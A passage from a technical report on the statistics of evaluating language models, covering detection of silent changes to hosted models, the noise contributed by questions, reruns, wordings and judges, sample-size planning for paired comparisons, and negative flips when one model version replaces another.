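where d is the difference between the two logits. At an exact tie, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. If an update raises d to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, which nobody could notice without an enormous number of samples. At a temperature of 0.01 it becomes 73%. If d had been 1 to start with, the first token would have a probability of practically 100% at this temperature both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result that, as the temperature approaches 0, small changes become undetectable from the first token if one token leads, but in almost all cases ever easier to detect if several are tied.

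The B3IT method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three samples per prompt, or 15 requests, compared with the 800 that Stability Monitor needs. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, but five such prompts will all do so in only about one check in a thousand.

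In the laboratory, the researchers altered nine open models by further training, deleting parameters or adding noise. B3IT distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5, at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also uses only the output reached 0.61 at a similar cost. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training.

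Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two more changes, in DeepSeek-V3 at other providers, may reflect a similar replacement. The other five have no outside confirmation. B3IT also can't monitor every endpoint, since the researchers found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 they searched.

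### Daily benchmarks

Unlike the two detectors, GardenBench checks whether answers are right. It has about 100 short tasks, including identifying birds from photographs, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran it on 16 models between August 17 and August 31, 2026, testing most of them daily and the most expensive ones less often. Scores fluctuated enough to change the ranking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on August 17 but lower on August 23 and 26. No model showed a consistent trend, but the researchers still suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

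Ordinary noise could produce the same result. Suppose each model's variance within questions is 0.05, the figure for the imaginary model C. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation between reruns of √(0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points, and the gap between two such models has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If the true lead is one point, GPT-5.6 Sol would score lower than GPT-5.5 on more than a third of days even if neither model changed. GardenBench tested each model at most once a day, so it has no same-day reruns from which to measure the noise.

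In an earlier trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score on July 26 and dropped the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection, but chance also tends to produce a drop right after a record high, and a single run each day isn't enough to rule that out.

GardenBench also requires an exact match with the reference answer, so it marks a correct reply wrong if the model adds an explanation. A model's score can therefore change when it writes more or less, even if the facts it gives stay the same.

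### Telling noise from drift

A single changed answer is weak evidence of drift, because some errors come and go between reruns anyway. An evaluator needs several runs on each date to see whether answers differ more between dates than between runs on the same date. Those runs should cover different times of day, because batch sizes depend on how busy the server is and a quiet hour may not be typical.

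How long a difference lasts is also informative. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the old and new patterns each lasted at least four days. This rule excludes brief fluctuations, but it can also miss real faults that come and go or affect only some requests. Suppose a model normally answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, but 16% of requests go to a faulty server where the error rate is 80%. The overall error rate rises to 21%, so someone who asks ten times will see about two errors instead of one and probably won't suspect a fault.

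Evidence other than the answers themselves can settle questions that statistics can't, as Together AI's changelog and Parasail's confirmation did. With an open model, an evaluator can also run a copy on their own hardware and ask it the same questions. If the copy's answers stay the same while the hosted model's answers change, the cause is probably on the provider's side. If the graded results for both change together, the judge may have changed, and the evaluator can check this by regrading old answers.

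A confirmed change in a model's replies may not affect how many factual errors it makes. Parasail's new hardware altered the replies enough to trigger an alarm, but possibly only the phrasing changed. The energy distance also does not distinguish gains in accuracy from losses. It is 0.18 whether the share of "Canberra" falls from 90% to 60% or rises from 60% to 90%, although the first change quadruples the error rate and the second cuts it to a quarter. An update could also introduce a false date for one treaty without changing the replies to any of the prompts that a detector uses. Determining whether the model has become less accurate requires grading its answers to factual questions, with reruns before and after the change.

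## How many questions and reruns does a fair comparison need?

A model that gets 30% of a benchmark wrong might get 28% or 32% wrong on other questions of the same kind. Its error rate on the same questions can also change between reruns, because some of its answers vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions "data noise" and the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers "prediction noise". The framework comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite set of similar ones.

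### The standard error of an average

If an evaluator asks N questions and runs each one K times, the standard error of the average error rate is

√[Var(pᵢ)/N + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(N × K)].

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the average over all similar questions with unlimited reruns. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured average. The first term in the standard error formula contains the variance between questions described earlier, and the second contains the variance within questions. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs per question shrinks only the second.

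For the imaginary model C, with variances of 0.16 between questions and 0.05 within them, the formula gives:

| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 |

Four hundred extra answers more than halve the standard error if they come from new questions, but hardly change it if they come from reruns. In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model.

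A common mistake is to treat reruns as new questions. Zhou and colleagues ran 99 problems five times each. Counting these as 495 independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems. For someone who cares only about those 99 problems, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty and only the second term counts. This is the case for a company whose chatbot answers a fixed list of customer questions. With 100 such questions, five runs instead of one would reduce model C's standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0.

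The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error. Similarly, ten questions about one treaty provide less evidence than ten questions about different treaties.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise. Suppose a model's error rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Greedy decoding turns every error rate into 0 or 1, which removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but reruns can remove up to two thirds of it at the original temperature and none of it with greedy decoding.

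### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer different sets of questions, one set may simply be easier. A paired comparison avoids this by giving both models the same questions and subtracting their results question by question. The variance of the difference is then

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is large if the two models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the data noise cancels out.

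Suppose a new version of model C has the same error rate as the old one on every question. If each version answers a different set of 1,000 questions once, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.0 points. If both answer the same 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.0 points. With five runs per question, it falls to 1.8 points for different questions and 0.45 for the same questions. Reruns help much more in the paired comparison because the only noise left is prediction noise, which reruns average out.

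Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the sampled answers. This is consistent with the small benefit of reruns that Zhou and colleagues found, because their result concerns the score of one model, where question difficulty doesn't cancel.

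Wang illustrates the gain using models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The last column gives the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
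| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Reruns are valuable here because HumanEval has only 164 problems. New questions are still the better choice if they take no more resources than reruns. In the example with the two versions of model C, asking 5,000 questions once gives the same standard error, 0.45, as asking 1,000 questions five times. If the versions' error rates differed on individual questions, the 5,000 questions would give the smaller standard error.

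Wang's finding also has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Factual recall may be another exception. In the trivia experiments by Simhi and colleagues, very few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, which leaves little prediction noise for reruns to remove.

With enough reruns, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. Reruns can establish that the second model is better, but taking the majority vote over many answers to each question would bring both close to 100% accuracy. Evaluators also have to decide how large a difference matters in practice.

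### A worked example

An evaluator asks an old and a new version of a model the same 1,000 factual questions, once each. The result changes from right to wrong on 30 questions and from wrong to right on 45, so the new version has a net gain of 15 right answers, or 1.5 percentage points.

The unchanged results don't favour either version, so the test uses only the 75 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √75, or 8.66. Dividing the observed gap by this figure gives

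z = (45 − 30)/√(45 + 30) = 15/8.66 = 1.73.

This falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to 3.2 points. The evaluator can't rule out that the new version is no better, but also hasn't shown that the versions are equal. An unpaired test would make the evidence look much weaker, with a z of only 0.73 if both versions are about 70% accurate.

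With the same proportions of changes, about 1,280 questions would bring z to 1.96. That is still too few for a dependable test, because a true gain of 1.5 points would come out below 1.5, and so miss the threshold, in about half of such experiments. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the common standard that a test should detect a real difference 80% of the time. This requires an expected z of about 2.80, or about 2,600 questions in this example.

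Many published rankings don't meet that standard. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to detect with that many questions. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six. On an older leaderboard, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

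Reruns might settle the worked example, depending on why the 75 results changed. If all the changes came from answers that vary between runs, and the average gain stayed at 1.5 points, five runs of each version would raise z to about 3.9. But z would stay at 1.73, however many runs the evaluator added, if all the changes came from lasting differences between the versions. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart with only one run of each version.

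The simple formula for z applies only when each version is run once. With several runs, the evaluator averages each version's results on each question and subtracts one version's average from the other's, which gives 1,000 differences. To get z, the evaluator divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √1,000.

For planning such a test, Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap δ 80% of the time:

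N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' error rates, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the models' variances within questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, but the assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 1/12. With 1/12, the same increase in runs reduces the gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

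### Noise from wordings and judges

Reruns don't average out the effect of a particular wording or judge. If a certain phrasing of the instructions costs a model two points, it does so on every run. When an evaluator wants a result that holds for other reasonable wordings and judges, the squared standard error needs two more terms. In simplified form, they are

Var(wording)/W + Var(judge)/J,

where W and J are the numbers of wordings and judges, and the variances describe how far each one shifts the average score. Neither term contains N or K. Suppose model C answers 10,000 questions once, which gives a standard error of 0.46 points, and that its average varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true standard error is then 1.1 points. Dividing the same 10,000 questions among four wordings brings it down to about 0.7, at no extra cost in answers.

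In a comparison of two models, a shift that affects both scores equally cancels out. A question wording or judge that favours one model still biases the comparison, and more reruns would only measure that bias more precisely.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares reruns with rewordings. Two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to be one right and one wrong than two answers to the same wording. When models had five attempts at each question, using five wordings instead of one lowered the share of questions they got right every time by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the share they got right at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Testing a single wording therefore makes a model look more reliable than it is for users who word the question differently.

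An evaluator still needs some reruns to separate the two effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance among question difficulty, prompt changes and reruns, but it has only one run for each version of a question. The share for prompt changes therefore includes any variation between runs, so the paper treats that share as an upper limit.

Asking one judge several times has similar limits, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model acted as the judge on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise the better of two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

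If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the evaluator can correct the average for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the formula

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If these are 95% and 90%, a measured accuracy of 78% is corrected to (0.78 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 80%. Both shares are estimated from a limited sample, which adds uncertainty to the corrected figure. The correction adjusts only the average and doesn't identify which answers the judge misgraded.

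### How large each source of noise is

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated these components for several kinds of test and found that they varied widely between tests. In one experiment, three judges rated the safety of 141 replies from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular replies made up another 17%. Reruns contributed less than 0.5%. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

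On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and differences between wordings for less than 3%. A plan based on the variance components added new questions until all 200 were in use, then added wordings. With the same number of model calls, running every question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

Messing also shows how a large sample can mislead. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, the target was the average verdict across three judges and five wordings. A 95% interval calculated from one judge and one wording was wide enough to work reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval narrowed around the wrong value and contained the target only 78% of the time.

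A large variance component doesn't always show where the variation comes from. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers 12,933 answers to questions about 20 brands in eight languages. Software rated how positive each answer was. The language of the question explained 26.5% of the variance in the ratings, and the brand explained 1.5%. Without the English answers, the share for language fell to 5.1%. The English answers may really have been more negative, but English was also the only one of the eight languages in the software's documented training data for this task. Żatuchin can't separate these explanations and has withdrawn an earlier version's advice on how to divide a budget.

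Another corrected study of brands shows why a fixed number of runs makes a poor rule. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, counted the brands that models named in their recommendations. For telling 250 different questions apart, five runs had a reliability of 0.96. For telling apart five versions of one question about gifts, five runs reached only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The first edition recommended set numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that the underlying figures came from synthetic data. The replacement is to run a pilot and calculate

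runs needed = 4 × variance within questions/variance between questions.

This follows from the Spearman-Brown formula for a target reliability of 0.80. For model C it gives 1.25, so two runs are enough.

For benchmarks scored by judges, Anand calculated how many questions one judge needs to match the reliability of several. On MT-Bench with its original scoring instructions, two judges with 30 questions distinguish systems as reliably as one judge with 77, with a coefficient of 0.75. Reaching 0.78 takes three judges with 30 questions or one judge with 209. One judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of questions. The scoring instructions mattered even more, since replacing the original ones with a general scale from 0 to 5 raised the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 with 30 questions from three to 18.

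Judges disagreed much less in Anand's direct comparisons of two answers, but the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That exceeds the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so an evaluator has to present every pair in both orders.

### Spending a fixed budget

A pilot with two or three runs of each question, in at least two wordings, gives a rough idea of where the noise comes from. If a judge does the grading, a second judge should grade some of the same answers. What to add after the pilot depends on the purpose of the comparison.

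For the average score of one model, new questions should come first, unless they are expensive. A factual question needs a reference answer that someone has checked, which can cost far more than another reply from a model. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per question as

K = √[(variance within/variance between) × (cost of a question/cost of an answer)].

For model C, five runs are best if a new question costs 80 times as much as an answer. In their own data, a second run was worth considering only when a question cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. An evaluator can also repeat only some of the questions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used disagreements between repeated runs to calculate narrower confidence intervals. On a programming benchmark, their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from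 uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 answers per model.

To compare two versions, the evaluator should give both the same questions, wordings and judges. The formula for K still applies, but with the variances of the paired difference, so more reruns are usually worthwhile. Once every available question is in use, spreading the remaining runs over several wordings is better than repeating one, because it reduces prediction noise equally and also reduces wording noise. Adding judges is worthwhile if the pilot shows that they disagree about which version is better. An evaluator who will always use the same panel can treat it as part of the test. In Kishore's simulation, treating the panel this way raised the reliability of a score from three judge models and four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then holds only for those three judges.

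Judging whether a model reliably knows a single fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug, takes more runs of that question; adding other questions doesn't help. After K runs, the standard error of the question's error rate pᵢ is √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K]. If the model is wrong half the time, that is 16 points after ten runs and 5 points after 100. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running every question a few times and then distributing the remaining runs in proportion to each question's standard deviation. If one question has an error rate of 50% and another 10%, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so out of 80 runs the first gets 50 and the second 30.

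That split gives the most precise average over the two questions. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) instead splits runs to keep the largest error on any single item small, which suits individual verdicts better. Making the two standard errors equal would take about 59 runs for the first question and 21 for the second. With either split, questions that look stable in the pilot should still get more runs, because a question with a 20% error rate gives the same result three times in a row about half the time.

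Runs that test whether the model knows a fact should cover several wordings of the question, while runs that test one fixed prompt in a product should all use that prompt. Extra gradings help mainly with answers on which the judge's verdict varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single grading matched the majority of 50 gradings 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three gradings on average, but 15 for the questions on which the judge changed its verdict most often. For important questions, a person should also check the answer against the reference.

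## What happens to individual answers when a version is replaced?

An update can raise a model's score and still turn some of its right answers into wrong ones. In the earlier example with two versions and 1,000 questions, 45 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, but a release announcement would probably include only the net gain of 1.5 percentage points. The same gain could come from 15 improvements and no losses, or from several hundred changes that nearly cancel out.

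### Churn and negative flips

This problem predates large language models. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied it in classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Companies retrain these programs as new data comes in. The researchers defined churn as the share of examples on which the old and new classifiers disagree. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new classifier corrects 1% of the examples and changes no other answers, churn is 1%. If it instead corrects all the old errors, which are 10% of the examples, but makes new errors on another 9%, churn is 19%.

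High churn makes an improvement harder to confirm. With 1% churn, the new classifier is right in every disagreement, so checking ten disagreements is enough to show that it is better. With 19% churn, it is right in only ten of every 19 disagreements, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that confirming the improvement would take almost 1,000 checks. They also point out that unnecessary changes disorient users and disrupt software that relies on the classifier's output.

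In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied negative flips, the harmful part of churn, in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. They trained two image-recognition networks of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers from which training started. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equally common, replacing one network with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. The researchers attribute this to many different networks reaching the same error rate by failing on different examples. A new version will therefore lose some right answers unless its training ties it to the old one.

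Two versions can also give different wrong answers to a question with many possible answers. Churn leaves out such cases if it counts only changes between right and wrong. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) studied an AI system whose model stayed the same while the documents it searched changed. The answers to 40 of 400 questions changed in a way that persisted across reruns. For 35 of those 40, no answer before or after the change matched the reference, so this kind of churn measure would leave them out.

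### Two rates with the same name

Researchers use two formulas for the negative flip rate. Yan and colleagues divide by the number of all questions:

negative flip rate = (right before and wrong now) / (all questions).

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a study of ways to predict negative flips, divide by the number of questions that the old version got right:

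negative flip rate = (right before and wrong now) / (right before).

The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old version's accuracy. If the old version answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one gets 30 of those 700 wrong, the first rate is 3.0% (30 of 1,000) and the second is 4.3% (30 of 700).

The results can diverge much further if the old version was weak. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured negative flips in updates of open models from 2023. The table shows its results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper reports the first rate, and the last two columns follow from it. The last column uses a third measure from Yan and colleagues, which divides the first rate by the product of the old version's accuracy and the new version's error rate. A value of 100% would mean that the two versions' errors are unrelated.

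| Update | Accuracy | Negative flips, share of all questions | Negative flips, share of earlier right answers | Compared with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% | 84% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% | 52% |
| Vicuna 1.3 → Vicuna 1.5 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% | 62% |

The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 has the lowest rate by the first formula and the highest by the second. Phi 1 solved so few problems that few could become failures, but Phi 1.5 failed more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

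The share of all answers that change from correct to wrong is easy to confuse with the share of previously correct answers that do. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a text is to a search query and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They write that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the correct grades of its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini, but the figure must be a share of all grades. Accuracy fell from 56–60% to 36–39% across the two test sets, so more than a third of the correct grades must have been lost. A loss of 28.0% of all grades is about half of the previously correct ones.

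### Small gains and many flips

Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips in updates that brought little or no gain in accuracy. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1, and 10.3% of all questions were negative flips. Phi 2 was 8.3 points more accurate than Phi 1.5, and 3.1% of questions were negative flips. Because these rates count all questions, they can be low when the old version was very weak and had few right answers to lose, as the Phi 1 example shows. On HellaSwag, however, the Llama update also had the higher rate as a share of the old version's right answers, at 14% compared with 4% for the update to Phi 2.

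Each model in these tests had an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specialises it for one task. An update replaced the underlying model and retrained the adapter, so some of the flips may come from the retraining, as in the experiment with identical image networks. Echterhoff and colleagues report that repeating the training in one case barely changed the accuracy, but they do not report how many individual answers changed.

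Their method for reducing flips, MUSCLE, trains a further "compatibility adapter" in three steps:

1. It starts from a copy of the adapter already trained for the new version.
2. It goes through the training texts for the task one token at a time and checks whether the model with this adapter predicts the correct next token.
3. If the prediction is correct, training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the new version. If it is wrong, training pulls them towards those of the old version, which may have known the answer.

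In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% of questions to 6.1%, a reduction of 40%. Part of the reduction comes from accuracy rising from 72.9% to 79.5%, since a model with fewer wrong answers can produce fewer negative flips. As a share of the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, negative flips fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

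The method worked less well when the new version was much better than the old one. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced negative flips on HellaSwag by only 5%, and from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 it increased them by 8%. On GSM8K, making Phi 1.5 compatible with the very weak Phi 1 lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. The method also requires both models' token probabilities, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change the token vocabulary.

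MUSCLE also trains the new version to repeat the old one's mistakes where it would otherwise make different ones. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have learned to cope with familiar mistakes. That is plausible when the mistakes are obvious, but a user who has never noticed a false statement gains nothing from seeing it again. In earlier work, Yan and colleagues trained a new image-recognition network to match the old one's output, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. When both networks had the same design, negative flips fell from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, and the error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points.

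### Flips that chance produces

Any test that runs each version once will find negative flips even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose each of 200 questions has a 90% chance of a right answer under both versions. The chance that a question is right in the first run and wrong in the second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the evaluator should expect 18 negative flips. There should also be about 18 flips in the other direction, so about 36 of the 200 answers, or 18%, would change between two identical models.

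The share of questions that will flip from right to wrong by chance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within questions, where pᵢ is the probability of answering question i correctly. An evaluator can measure this baseline by running the old version twice and counting the right answers that become wrong in the second run. An update has caused a net loss of individual right answers only to the extent that right-to-wrong flips between versions exceed this baseline.

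Comparing single runs also misses real changes. If an update lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the old version will be right and the new one wrong in only 36% of such comparisons. Greedy decoding can hide a change too, because a model whose probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 55% will still give that answer every time.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's score improves after therapy, because scores also vary without treatment. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which compares the change in a patient's score with the change expected from noise alone. In April 2026, Cacioli applied the index to language models, with questions in place of patients.

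The study used 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Two pairs of open models with seven to eight billion parameters answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. One pair was Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and the other was Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the latter with its reasoning mode off. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each version, find the share of right answers to each question, p.
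2. Estimate the reliability r of these shares. Cacioli split the ten answers to each question at random into two groups of five, correlated the groups' results and used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all ten. The study used the median of 1,000 such splits.
3. Calculate each version's standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of p across questions × √(1 − r). For Llama 3 this is 0.058, and for Llama 3.1 it is 0.062.
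4. Combine the two into the standard error of a difference, √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide each question's change in p by this figure. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

For example, if Llama 3 answers a question correctly seven times out of ten and Llama 3.1 four times, the index is −0.3/0.085, or −3.5, and the question counts as reliably worse. A change in p must be at least 1.96 × 0.085, or 0.167, to count as reliable. With ten answers per question, p changes in steps of 0.1, so a shift of two answers is enough.

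| | Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Reliability of one run | 0.78 and 0.74 | 0.89 and 0.96 |
| Reliability of ten runs | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Smallest change that counts | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | physics | law |

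Gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points came with reliable changes on more than a fifth of the questions. The two updates mostly affected different questions. Among the 431 questions that Cacioli could analyse for both families, the correlation between the two families' changes was only 0.11.

Questions with low accuracy tended to improve, and those with high accuracy tended to get worse. Some of this is unavoidable, because a question that a model always gets wrong can't get worse, and questions that scored high partly by luck tend to score lower the next time. Cacioli argues that this effect doesn't explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law. Random noise doesn't easily explain this pattern either, because it should make gains and losses about equally common in every subject.

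### How much of this churn is real?

The threshold of 0.167 is too low for questions whose answers vary. When the chance of a right answer is 50%, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard error of 0.22, so a change must be at least about 0.44 to be significant. In the example where right answers fall from seven to four, the index is −3.5, which should arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a 37% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance.

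The threshold is so low because the standard error is averaged over all 2,000 questions, including those that a model always got right or always got wrong, which add no noise and pull the average down. Cacioli then excluded more than half the questions for this reason (1,048 for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen) but applied the same threshold to the rest. Averaging the Llama pair's noise over only the 952 remaining questions would raise the threshold to about 0.24, so that a question would have to change by at least three answers out of ten. Even that would be too low for questions that a model gets right about half the time. With a threshold of two answers, a question whose chance of a right answer stays at 50% is counted as reliably changed half the time, and one that stays at 90% about a quarter of the time.

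Cacioli considers the single threshold conservative because separate thresholds for different levels of difficulty showed even more change. According to the binomial calculation, however, the single threshold is not conservative for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli acknowledges that a model built for binomial counts would handle the unequal noise better.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted the changes. Qwen 3 did better on 306 questions, just above the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts (299). It did worse on 254, which is below that percentile, so by the study's own test, chance could account for that number.

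This test also seems to check only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether noise could have produced Qwen's 560 reliable changes. The paper calls the shuffling "block-level", which suggests that it swapped the two versions' complete sets of ten answers to a question. That would reverse the direction of a change without altering its size, so Qwen would still have 560 reliable changes after every shuffle, about half of them deteriorations. The 95th percentile would then be about 299, which matches the reported figure.

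The Llama figures also contradict each other. The percentages for the whole benchmark correspond to 426 changed questions, and the paper gives the same number when it describes the size of the changes. But for the 952 remaining questions alone, it reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 changes. If 591 is correct, churn for the Llama pair was about 30%, higher than Qwen's 28%, although Cacioli describes the Llama update as minor. If 426 is correct, there were about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither number exceeds the reported 95th percentile of 229.

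Large shifts are better evidence of real change. About 470 of Qwen's 560 changed questions (84%) shifted by at least four answers out of ten. Noise would produce only about 75 shifts of that size, even if all 652 Qwen questions had an unchanged 50% chance of a right answer. For Llama, using the lower count, about 300 questions shifted this much, compared with at most 110 from noise. By this rough calculation, the chance of a right answer really changed for at least a tenth of the benchmark's questions between the Llama versions and at least a fifth between the Qwen versions. This supports the main finding, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

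Cacioli also compared the index with one greedy answer per question for the Llama pair. The greedy answers changed between right and wrong on 329 questions, and the index classed 83 of these (25%) as not reliably changed. Those 83 are about 5% of the 1,572 questions that the index classed as unchanged, not 25% as the abstract states. Of the 425 changes that the index classed as reliable, 179 (42%) did not appear in the greedy answers. Some of those 179 were probably noise, because the threshold was low.

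### Updates of frontier models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, provide much stronger evidence on current models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, changing only the model name between tests, and collected 135,000 answers. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), a selection of hard problems from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

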